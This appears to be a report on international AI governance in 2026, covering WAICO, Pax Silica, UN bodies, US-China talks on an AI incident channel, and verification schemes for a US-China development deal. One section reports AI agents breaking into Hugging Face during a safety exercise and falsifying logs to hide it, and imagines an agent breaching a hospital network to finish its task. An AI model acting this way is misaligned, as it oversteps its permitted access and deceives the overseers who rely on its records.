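SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an analysis from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists WAICO's priorities as training people, supporting joint research, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and helping the UN play a larger role. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping presenting WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South (mainly developing countries).

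The help on offer is modest so far. According to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Even if all went to WAICO's 37 other members, each would get an average of about 27 a year.

According to Sytnik, each member has one vote in the Council, which decides by consensus if it can and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. China therefore could not impose a decision by itself. If all 38 founders ratified and voted, a decision would need 26 votes, so the 13 African members in SESEC's list could block it by voting together.

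China has more influence over what happens before a vote. It hosts the headquarters and keeps the treaty, and the agreement does not require the chair to rotate between regions in a fixed order. WAICO can accept voluntary contributions from states, companies and individuals, with no limit on any donor's share and no compulsory public register of donations. It also has no permanent independent body of scientific advisers, although it plans to help coordinate technical standards. Members without their own experts may adopt Chinese standards because nobody else has drafted any. SESEC thinks it is too early to tell whether this will happen.

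The agreement covers only civilian AI. It aims to make AI safe, but members settle disputes by consultation, without compulsory arbitration. Joining therefore commits a government to little, which helps explain why so many could sign within weeks.

### The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue

Every UN member can take part in the UN's own talks on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel's 40 experts summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in an annual report, which, like the International AI Safety Report, does not prescribe policies. They present it to the Dialogue, where governments and others exchange views. Neither body deals with military AI, and neither can make rules for developers or inspect them.

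The United States and China presented rival positions at the Dialogue in July 2026. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that American officials warned that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Chinese officials called their country's cheap open models a public good that could reduce inequality between nations. The two sides were partly addressing different subjects, since China's argument was about who gets to use AI and the American one was about how much to regulate it. Neither position specifies what should happen when a model becomes too dangerous to release.

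Chatham House doubts that the UN can do much more for now. The UN cannot override its members on technology, its budget is shrinking, and negotiation by consensus tends to produce whatever the least willing state will accept. These are good reasons not to expect binding rules from the Dialogue. They apply less to the Panel, which only has to assess evidence. The Panel's work overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, but this could be useful, because if two groups of scientists with different sponsors agreed about a danger, governments would find it harder to dismiss the finding as one side's propaganda.

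| Body | Purpose | Members | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | Secure supplies of chips, minerals, energy and other inputs for AI | 25 signatories in August 2026 | No binding rules; the United States controls many of the chips and approvals that members want |
| WAICO | Training, technology sharing and common approaches to AI governance | 38 founding members, most of which have yet to ratify | The Council decides by consensus or two-thirds majority; no compulsory arbitration |
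| UN Scientific Panel | Summarise the evidence on AI | 40 experts | An annual report that does not prescribe policy |
| UN Global Dialogue | Exchange views on AI governance | Open to all 193 UN members | None |

### Who belongs to which group

The National named 21 members of Pax Silica in June 2026, and SESEC lists 37 members of WAICO. Kazakhstan is the only state on both lists. The Astana Times also names Qatar, a Pax Silica member, among WAICO's founders, but SESEC does not list it.

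A dash in the table means that a state is not on the relevant list. The lists omit a few members of Pax Silica and one of WAICO, so a dash is strong evidence that a state is not a member only if its membership would have been widely reported. The last column shows which states helped to found the network of AI safety institutes in 2024.

| State | Pax Silica | WAICO | Institute network (founders) |
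|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Member | – | Yes |
| China | – | Member | – |
| Kazakhstan | Member | Member | – |
| Singapore | Member | Considering an invitation | Yes |
| South Korea | Member | – | Yes |
| India | Member | – | – |
| UAE | Member | – | – |
| France | Through the EU | – | Yes |
| Canada | Guest at the launch | – | Yes |
| Kenya | – | Member | Yes |
| Brazil | – | Member | – |
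| Indonesia | – | Member | – |
| Bangladesh | – | Observer | – |
| Saudi Arabia | Early talks in January 2026 | – | – |
| Nigeria | – | – | – |

States do not divide neatly into two rival blocs. Kenya belongs to WAICO but also helped the United States and its partners to found a network. Canada, a G7 member, has joined neither WAICO nor Pax Silica. Over 100 of the UN's 193 members are in neither group, even if every EU country is counted as a member of Pax Silica. Many of them are probably among the 118 that took part in none of the main AI efforts outside the UN before 2025.

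The groups also differ in what they offer. A government can want both American chips and Chinese training courses, and nothing in either group's published aims rules this out. A serious conflict would arise if the United States made loyalty a condition of supply, as the draft warning suggests, or if WAICO adopted technical standards that American products did not meet.

### Autonomous weapons: talks that moved forward

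On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to produce a text. Governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

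Only nine months earlier, most of the countries at the military AI summit in A Coruña had declined to sign its final document. The difference may be partly that governments in A Coruña had to endorse finished principles, whereas in Geneva they agreed to write something they can still weaken or reject. The decision also shows the advantage of a permanent forum. A subject can stay on its agenda through years of failure, while each host of an AI summit can drop promises from the previous summit.

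Two years is quick for an arms agreement, but developers will release several generations of frontier models before the experts finish.

### Whether several bodies are worse than one

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) compared AI with older areas of international cooperation in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* They found arguments on both sides:

- A central body can have more political power, and it spares small states the cost of sending experts to many different meetings.
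- It may also be slow to create and slow to adapt. Trade negotiations, for example, took much longer as more countries joined.
- Strict rules discourage states from joining, so a body that wants every state as a member may have to settle for weak ones.
- With several bodies, a state can take its business to whichever one suits it, a practice known as forum shopping. This can weaken rules, but it can also get round a deadlock.

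The history of landmines illustrates the last point. In the 1990s, campaigners dissatisfied with UN arms talks turned to a separate process among willing states, which produced a ban in 1997. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the ban.

Cihon and his co-authors concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to persist for now and recommended watching whether the separate bodies learned to coordinate. Six years later, the safety institutes coordinate their tests, and WAICO's agreement promises support for the UN. But Pax Silica and WAICO bring together different states around different powers, and no procedure connects them.

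The strongest support for a single framework among recent proposals comes from a group convened by a Chinese organisation. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, argue that national rules cannot contain risks that cross borders and propose a system centred on the UN. They criticise export controls for reducing governments' willingness to cooperate. The argument about borders is sound, and experts from several countries contributed. But the report also praises China's proposal for WAICO, a separate organisation headquartered in Shanghai, which fits poorly with a system centred on the UN. UN Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative.

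Others argue for accepting fragmentation. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* predicts that useful rules will emerge where people apply AI, in banks, hospitals and city governments, rather than at summits. This is convincing for many everyday uses. A bank in Brazil and a bank in Japan can follow different rules on AI in lending without endangering each other's customers. But the article does not extend the argument to infrastructure such as chips, and it gives no reason to expect a hospital's purchasing rules to stop a developer abroad from releasing a dangerous model.

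*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) offers evidence that separate international bodies may agree more than they appear to. Turbov's team analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine bodies, including the UN, NATO and the African Union. They expected the bodies to split along geopolitical lines, but found similar priorities, such as accountability, data protection, jobs and security. Turbov calls this functional equivalence, meaning that different rules can achieve the same end.

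Turbov's main example is transparency. The Asia-Pacific forum APEC stresses that people should keep the final authority over decisions. The Southeast Asian group ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms, and the G20 relies on shared principles. Turbov thinks all four let people examine, contest and correct decisions. This claim is too strong, because someone who learns that AI helped to reject a loan application may still have no way to appeal. The study compares documents, so it shows what the organisations say they want but not whether their members act on it.

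Functional equivalence would be even harder to achieve for limits on frontier models. If one state limits computing power and another limits dangerous abilities, each has to judge whether the other's rule is as strict as its own. The shared priorities that Turbov reports do not include thresholds for frontier models.

For frontier safety, whether the United States and China belong to the same body matters more than how many bodies there are. The two could agree to limit most frontier models without creating a new organisation. For access to AI, training and everyday uses, several bodies may serve developing countries better than one, because competition for members gives each power a reason to offer more. Having several bodies mainly burdens small governments that have too few experts to follow every forum.

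Chatham House sees little chance of a binding agreement at present. The United States does not want to constrain its companies through treaties, and China cannot accept outside access to its developers' confidential models. It may take a crisis to make doing nothing worse than cooperating.

### Whether middle powers can broker

Tran's theory suggests that technically capable states between the two powers could help them cooperate. The theory starts from the premise that AI models are hard to understand. In one well-known case, a model labelled huskies as wolves because the pictures had snow in them. Methods for explaining a model's answers can contradict each other, and even complete access to the model may not reveal why it gave a particular answer.

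Regulators therefore have to rely on audits, certificates and records, much as medicine regulators approve a drug on the basis of trials without fully understanding how it works. This gives influence to whoever runs credible checks. Tran argues that because the United States and China cannot reliably verify each other's claims, a capable state with links to both could mediate between them or certify systems in a way both accept.

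Tran examines three such states. South Korea delays firm commitments and keeps its options open. Singapore works with different partners on different subjects and uses audits and certificates that fit several countries' rules. India tries to change the focus of the discussion. As G20 chair in 2023, it moved the emphasis from precaution and security towards development and inclusion.

These cases show that middle powers can protect their own interests, and in India's case shape an agenda, but they include no example of a middle power getting the United States and China to accept a limit or a test result. South Korea's gains were also fragile. Tran counts the country's place among the trusted partners in the AI Diffusion Rule as partial protection from export controls, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule within months. Tran presents the study as an initial exploration and does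 not claim to prove that a state's position causes its influence.

India's 2026 summit was a better test of whether a third country can broker agreement between the two powers, because both signed its declaration. India got their signatures by leaving out the subjects on which they disagreed. A broker that depends on both sides' goodwill will often be tempted to do this, and the result may keep them talking without reducing any danger.

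Singapore comes closest to the role Tran describes. It led the safety institutes' joint tests in ten languages, belongs to Pax Silica and is considering China's invitation to join WAICO. Its testers have the technical skill, and the United States and China both have reasons to stay on good terms with it. But the models in those tests were already public, so no developer had to share confidential information with Singapore. To certify an unreleased American or Chinese model, its testers would need access that neither government has promised. Chinese officials might also doubt the independence of a state that has agreed to help enforce its partners' technology controls.

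## What the United States and China agreed in 2026

In 2026 the United States and China resumed the direct talks on AI they had begun in 2024. By the end of September they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and to set up a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. Most of the public evidence comes from readouts, the summaries governments publish after a meeting. The two governments' readouts largely match on the dialogue and the channel, but American officials have also announced agreements that China has not confirmed.

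### Two precedents from 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, to carry out an understanding their presidents had reached in San Francisco. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) gives the Chinese foreign ministry's account. The ministry's head of North American affairs chaired the meeting with officials from the US State Department and National Security Council. Each side explained how it saw the risks and what it was doing about them. China wanted the UN to be the main forum for governing AI and complained about American restrictions on its AI industry.

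In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in War on the Rocks, 2026). The promise was easy to make, because a government loses little by keeping that decision for itself. It was also narrow, because a person could keep the final decision and still act on a false warning from an AI system.

The Trump administration held no AI talks with China until September 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

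### Beijing in May: a dialogue in principle

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Four days after the visit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides discussed the idea but did not formalise it. Both accounts can be true if the leaders agreed in principle and left the dates, subjects and officials for later.

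The two governments described the summit as a whole differently. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) for the May visit announced "historic deals" for American workers, farmers and industry. It also said the countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase China also uses. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the readouts and concluded that Washington was promoting deals while Beijing was promoting a doctrine. Beijing presents the AI dialogue as part of the "strategic stability" relationship, so it could also suspend the talks over a quarrel about Taiwan or tariffs.

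Trade negotiators took over the subject from the diplomats and technology officials who had led the Geneva round. According to an analysis from Fudan University, this was because the trade teams already met often, and the new talks would probably lean towards trade questions such as export controls.

### Washington in September: the dialogue and the channel

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, days before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Chinese commerce ministry's summary of that week's trade talks, *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*, says that the two men lead the AI dialogue, which comes under the trade talks, and had already held its first round. They agreed to hold the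 next round by the end of November.

Some news reports, such as Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, nevertheless described the talks scheduled for November as the first. Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, which fits the commerce ministry's account better.

The leaders endorsed the plan at their summit, which ended on 25 September. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the Chinese foreign ministry's readout announced a "China-US AI Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", while the White House readout used similar terms but replaced "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis.

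The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry did not confirm this and said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Its later statements still refer to artificial intelligence. The disagreement is harmless as long as both sides mean the same technology, but an agreement on incidents would need a definition that does not depend on either term.

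The Chinese readout also stated that "AI must be kept under human control" and that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse. War on the Rocks notes that this wording echoes the 2024 nuclear statement. The new wording covers all AI instead of only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which makes it so much vaguer that a government could claim to respect it with almost any system that can be switched off.

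### Shenzhen in November: human control, mostly by word of mouth

Before the third meeting of the year, Bessent said the two sides would exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in command. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also wanted to make progress on the direct channel for serious incidents, but warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

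Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks, and should ensure that AI always remains under human control. The readout presents this as Xi's view, not a joint decision, and does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel.

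The American account came mainly from interviews and press conferences. Trump said he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement.

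| Meeting | What American officials reported | What Chinese officials reported |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A set of practical deals and a relationship of "strategic stability" | An agreement to hold a government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits; an incident channel; agreement on the term "super intelligence" | A dialogue on risks and benefits; an incident channel; AI must stay under human control |
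| Shenzhen, November | Humans involved in any military decision (Bessent); guardrails are good (Trump) | Xi's call for closer coordination on safety risks and for lasting human control |

Bessent's claim would be the most important result of the three summits if China confirmed it and both sides agreed on its meaning. He described the rule as covering every military decision, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that he also said AI should not authorise major military operations by itself, which is much narrower. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether approving a whole operation would be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. If approving the operation were enough, an officer could approve an attack in the morning and leave a swarm of drones to choose targets for the rest of the day.

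Even a strict rule would leave considerable danger. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. War on the Rocks mentions a false AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026. Human officials were involved in that case too, so human involvement alone does not improve the information officials act on.

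### Whether the November exchange took place

The leaders' meeting does not seem to have counted as the next round of the dialogue. On 24 November, five days after it, a caption in the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described that round as due in November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reports that the two sides had confirmed the round for 27 November and had been settling the agenda and the participants. It is the only report that gives that date.

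In early December it was still unclear whether the two sides had met on 27 November and, if so, what they had agreed. They may have met without announcing a result, or postponed the meeting. It is therefore too early to call the dialogue either a working institution or a failure.

The planned agenda for the November talks at least gives a way to judge their outcome. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Chinese state media, cites a person close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that time was short in September and that the two countries would take up specific problems in November. The commentary suggests that they first agree on what makes a risk "major" and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one side fails to report.

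Experts who spoke to VOA set a lower standard. They thought exchanging information about recent incidents, safety practices and each side's view of the risks would be enough to show that both governments wanted to keep the channel open.

### How incident notification would work

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network while looking for a way to complete its task. Similar breaches have already happened. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in July 2026, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

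The company first has to notice the break-in and tell its government. It might not notice for some time if the agents falsify logs to hide what they have done, as they did in the July incident. Companies also do not always have to report what they find. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. California's frontier law requires some such reports, but Congress has not passed a national requirement, and a report to California does not automatically lead to a message to Beijing. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could move first and build trust while Washington moved slowly. But the channel is between national governments, so California could do little more than supply information to it.

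Officials then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. Triolo thinks unauthorised access by an autonomous agent would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on incidents that cause major physical or economic damage, for example if an AI system attacked a hospital's computers by accident and forced it to close. If the agent had only copied patient records, Triolo's trigger would require a notice but Chan's might not. A low threshold would produce many notices about minor events, and companies would resist it because each notice reveals a failure. With a high threshold, the warning might arrive only after doctors had lost access to patient records.

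The governments have not defined an "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether it would include a stolen model or a market crash. Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. This distinction would be hard to apply in the first hours after a break-in to a hospital's computers, because the hospital would see the same intrusion whether it was an accident or an attack.

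Next, an office in Washington has to contact its counterpart in Beijing. Neither government has said which offices these would be, and InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, noted in September that the channel had no starting date. Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but a finance minister and a vice-premier cannot investigate a computer intrusion at short notice. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, either in existing safety institutes or in new regulators. The United States has also had trouble getting China to answer. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

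To help the hospital, the Americans would have to explain how the agent got in, what it had changed and how to stop it, but those details might also reveal an unpatched software flaw or an ability of an unreleased model. Triolo expects how long the channel lasts to depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

Finally, the American company would need to shut down the agent, and the hospital would need to disconnect the affected computers and work from backups. Chinese officials would also have to decide whether to believe the explanation. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government could assure the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack. A quick and detailed notice would help, because the hospital could compare it with its own records. But a government that had ordered the intrusion could also send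 a notice, and the two sides have not agreed on any consequences if a notice proved false or never came. Sisson thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident that affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether an incident at one hospital would qualify.

The reverse case is harder because Chinese developers release most of the leading open-weight models. If somebody runs one of these models on a rented server and it enters an American hospital's network, its developer may never learn that this copy exists. No company would have anything to report, so the Americans would have to use the channel to ask about the incident instead of waiting for a warning. A system that relied only on developers' reports would miss such incidents.

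### What the agreements leave out

War on the Rocks describes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding between rivals without limiting what they build. The measures include no verification or enforcement, and either side can stop using them at any time. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself.

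None of the three summits produced a limit on the size, abilities or release of a model. The closest agenda item was testing before release, on which Bessent wanted to exchange good practice. Abiri argues in Caixin that the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system. That would go considerably further than comparing tests, which two governments can do without requiring their companies to run them. A shared requirement would also reopen the question of thresholds, which governments left unanswered after the Seoul summit.

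The channel also leaves out the private AI companies, which hold most of the information it is supposed to carry. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the competition itself would change little because companies on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage.

The two governments disagree about where the talks should lead. China's foreign ministry called them an important pathway for governing AI globally and wanted the UN to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak. Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Both governments can accept a bilateral channel for accidents because it requires neither a UN body nor a common rule.

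### A useful start, the most available or a gain for Beijing

Supporters point out that the channel does not depend on trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told Lim and Kok that the two sides need only acknowledge that they share some vulnerabilities, and that the channel could become their first mechanism specifically for managing an AI crisis. The hospital example supports Sun's argument, because neither country gains from a war or a trade embargo over an accident. Giving notice is also a much smaller concession than pausing development.

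Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, says the results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States is ahead, but China is near enough to think it can catch up, which makes both reluctant to accept limits. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks, but he also considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The three-way summit with President Vladimir Putin of Russia in Shenzhen offers some support for this view. The leaders declared that nobody could win a nuclear war, but they announced no arms control talks even for nuclear weapons, which governments understand far better than AI.

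McGuire's judgement is more convincing for limits on development than for the incident channel. The governments could name an office, define an incident and set a deadline without giving up any part of their AI programmes.

Other analysts think Beijing gained more. In *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), the Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen says Xi's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group says China won strategic space and the United States gained nothing strategically. Their evidence concerns the summits as a whole, including Taiwan, farm purchases and rare earth shipments, which remained far below their earlier level.

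On AI alone, the case is weaker. China gained standing because Trump described the two countries as the only leading players. It might also receive more information at first, because the best-known recent incidents involved American models. But the United States proposed the notification system and gave up no chip controls in exchange. It would also benefit whenever an early warning kept an accident from being mistaken for an attack.

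### The chip rule and the talks

The US Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips on 16 November, and the rule took effect three days later, the day the leaders met. China objected, but Xi still met Trump and called for closer coordination on AI safety, as Global Times (2026) reports. The timing suggests that each government can, for now, keep the dispute over chips separate from talks about accidents.

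Trump confirmed the American position the next day. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he was willing to work with China on safeguards but would keep the restrictions on advanced chips. He also repeated, "Whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, interpreted this as an attempt to manage risks jointly while the United States keeps its technological advantage. From Washington's point of view the two policies are consistent, because a government can try to slow a rival and still want to hear from it when something goes wrong.

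In practice, the AI dialogue is hard to separate from the disputes over chips and trade, because some of the same people are responsible for both. Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue, and his Treasury helped direct the drafting of the chip rule. He Lifeng negotiates on tariffs and minerals as well as AI. This gives the dialogue powerful sponsors, but it also makes it easy to trade an incident channel for a concession on chips, or to suspend the channel when other negotiations fail.

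The first test may come by 10 January 2027, when the trade truce expires. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi are likely to meet again before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

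## What a lasting agreement would need

The incident channel between the United States and China may help them deal with accidents, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. An agreement that set such limits would have to settle what the two countries may not develop, what each must declare, how the other checks the declaration, and how each may respond to a breach by the other. These terms depend on one another, because a more detailed limit needs more intrusive checks, and a check helps only if it uncovers a breach in time to respond.

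### The terms of Plan A

One of the most detailed proposals is Plan A, a year-by-year scenario that the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing. Instead, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. They let AI improve at a controlled pace until 2035, when it matches the best human experts, and then pause until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan is meant to spread over about a decade what might otherwise happen in a single year.

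Plan A has the following terms:

- Limit: neither country may let AI systems automate AI research so fast that their abilities leap ahead within months. The two countries set a ceiling on AI's abilities and raise it together.
- Declaration: each country lists its AI chips and large data centres, and companies publish how they train their models. Customers' conversations stay private.
- Checks: inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, and companies may train frontier models nowhere else.
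- Breach: each side can destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes the inspections in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies design and make advanced AI chips, so the two governments could order them to supply only licensed customers, and could send auditors to check that they comply. Most existing chips are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records would help inspectors trace the rest. The forecasters think inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, which would then be moved to data centres open to the other country's auditors.

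A cheating government could still use the missing 1.5 per cent. The forecasters calculate that a secret programme of that size would need more than ten years to reach runaway improvement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the world would be in even more danger without a deal. If a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, he reasons, today's giant data centres could do it in months. This is a good reason to prefer a deal to a race, but it doesn't make the deal safe. Better methods reduce the number of chips a dangerous model requires, so a hidden programme becomes more of a threat each year.

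Plan A is less clear about disputes that fall short of a breakdown. In Kokotajlo's example, a Chinese company tries a new training method that American officials consider dangerous but the Chinese regulator does not. The United States could protest, threaten tariffs or, in the extreme case, destroy data centres. No court or committee would decide who was right. The forecasters accept this because they want each country to regulate its own companies, but it leaves the steps between a complaint and an attack largely undefined.

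The plan gives itself, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a stricter draft that would halt the development of superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. It concedes that this would give up the American lead and might leak sensitive information. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the forecasters object to an open-ended halt mainly because treaties eventually collapse, and the race would then resume in worse conditions. They therefore want to make AI more capable in controlled steps while a treaty holds, and have it help with safety research. Their plan is better than a halt only if the controls work at each step.

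### What inspectors could check

Inspectors would have to establish whether the declared data centres obey the rules and whether any undeclared ones exist. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that the second is harder, because it means proving a negative. However many buildings a government opens to inspectors, it can't show that there are no others.

Computing power is the most promising thing to monitor, according to the UN advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Frontier models need a great deal of it, and it comes from physical chips. Governments can control where the chips go or change their design so that the chips report or restrict their own use.

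Counting chips is the simplest check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that inspectors could start at once if governments let them into data centres, where they would also install cameras to make sure that no chips leave. Later, chips might confirm their own location remotely.

Smuggling makes the first count of chips harder. If the Chinese government doesn't know where the smuggled chips on its territory are, it can't prove to the United States that no secret programme is using them, even if it wants a deal. Kokotajlo therefore thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them. Either change would make an honest declaration easier, though repeal would also shorten the American lead.

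A chip count doesn't reveal what the chips are doing. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how inspectors could find out:

1. Devices on the data centre's network record the traffic between machines.
2. The operator commits to its records in advance, so that it can't rewrite them later.
3. Inspectors choose some of the records at random.
4. A computer with no outside connection repeats the recorded work and compares the results.

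Checking a developer's records could distinguish training a model from serving customers, and confirm that a training run used the declared code and data. Random sampling would reduce the work. If a developer had falsified 5 per cent of its records, checking 60 at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. But a developer might describe dangerous work accurately and claim that its purpose was harmless. Kokotajlo warns that auditors could mistake the training of a much more capable model for safety research.

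Nobody has yet shown that the whole system works between rival states. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to prepare. *Verification for International AI Governance* expects checks of data centres to be possible within a few years if engineers develop new hardware and the two sides build a data centre they both trust. IFP recommends a consortium to develop the tools, along with hardware for testing them and a fully verifiable data centre. Plan A puts the initial cost of the hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars and estimates that it would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

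In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue that governments needn't wait for new technology. The United States and China could place inspectors inside each other's AI companies who could read messages, code and work logs but not change anything. The inspectors could also question staff and use AI to search the records. This access would make it possible to enforce specific rules, such as a ban on AI systems that conduct AI research by themselves.

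The drawback is that each country would learn nearly everything about the other's methods. Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies guard their secrets so poorly that a determined state can steal them anyway. Much probably does leak already, but a spy who obtains some files learns less than an inspector with complete access. A government that has tightened its controls on chips and distillation to protect a lead would find it hard to disclose the rest.

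| Check | What it can reveal | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Whether declared chips stay where they should | Possible now, with access | Size and location of data centres |
| Location reports from chips | The same, without a visit | Needs suitable chips | Location of chips |
| Network recording and repeated work | Whether chips are training a model, and how | One to a few years | Code and data, unless the checking computer reports only pass or fail |
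| Inspectors inside companies | What research a company is doing | Possible now, with access | Nearly all methods and internal messages |
| Public research logs, as in Plan A | The same, for everyone and in real time | Needs new rules and publishing systems | Training methods, to the whole world |

### What checking is worth to each side

The two governments will pay for monitoring only if the agreement is worth more to them than the monitoring costs. Gan models this as a game between a leader and a follower. Each country first decides whether to accept an agreement with a certain amount of monitoring. If both accept, each then decides whether to pause or advance in secret.

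Gan assigns each country the following payoffs, before the cost of monitoring:

| | Payoff to each country |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and the rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival advances | 0.6 |

The payoffs are based on simple assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and full control of the future is worth another 4. The two countries split control equally unless one breaks away, so each gets 3 if they avoid catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause and 40 per cent if both race. Pausing also reduces each country's payoff by 0.2, and racing reduces it by 0.8. Pausing together is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and racing is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.

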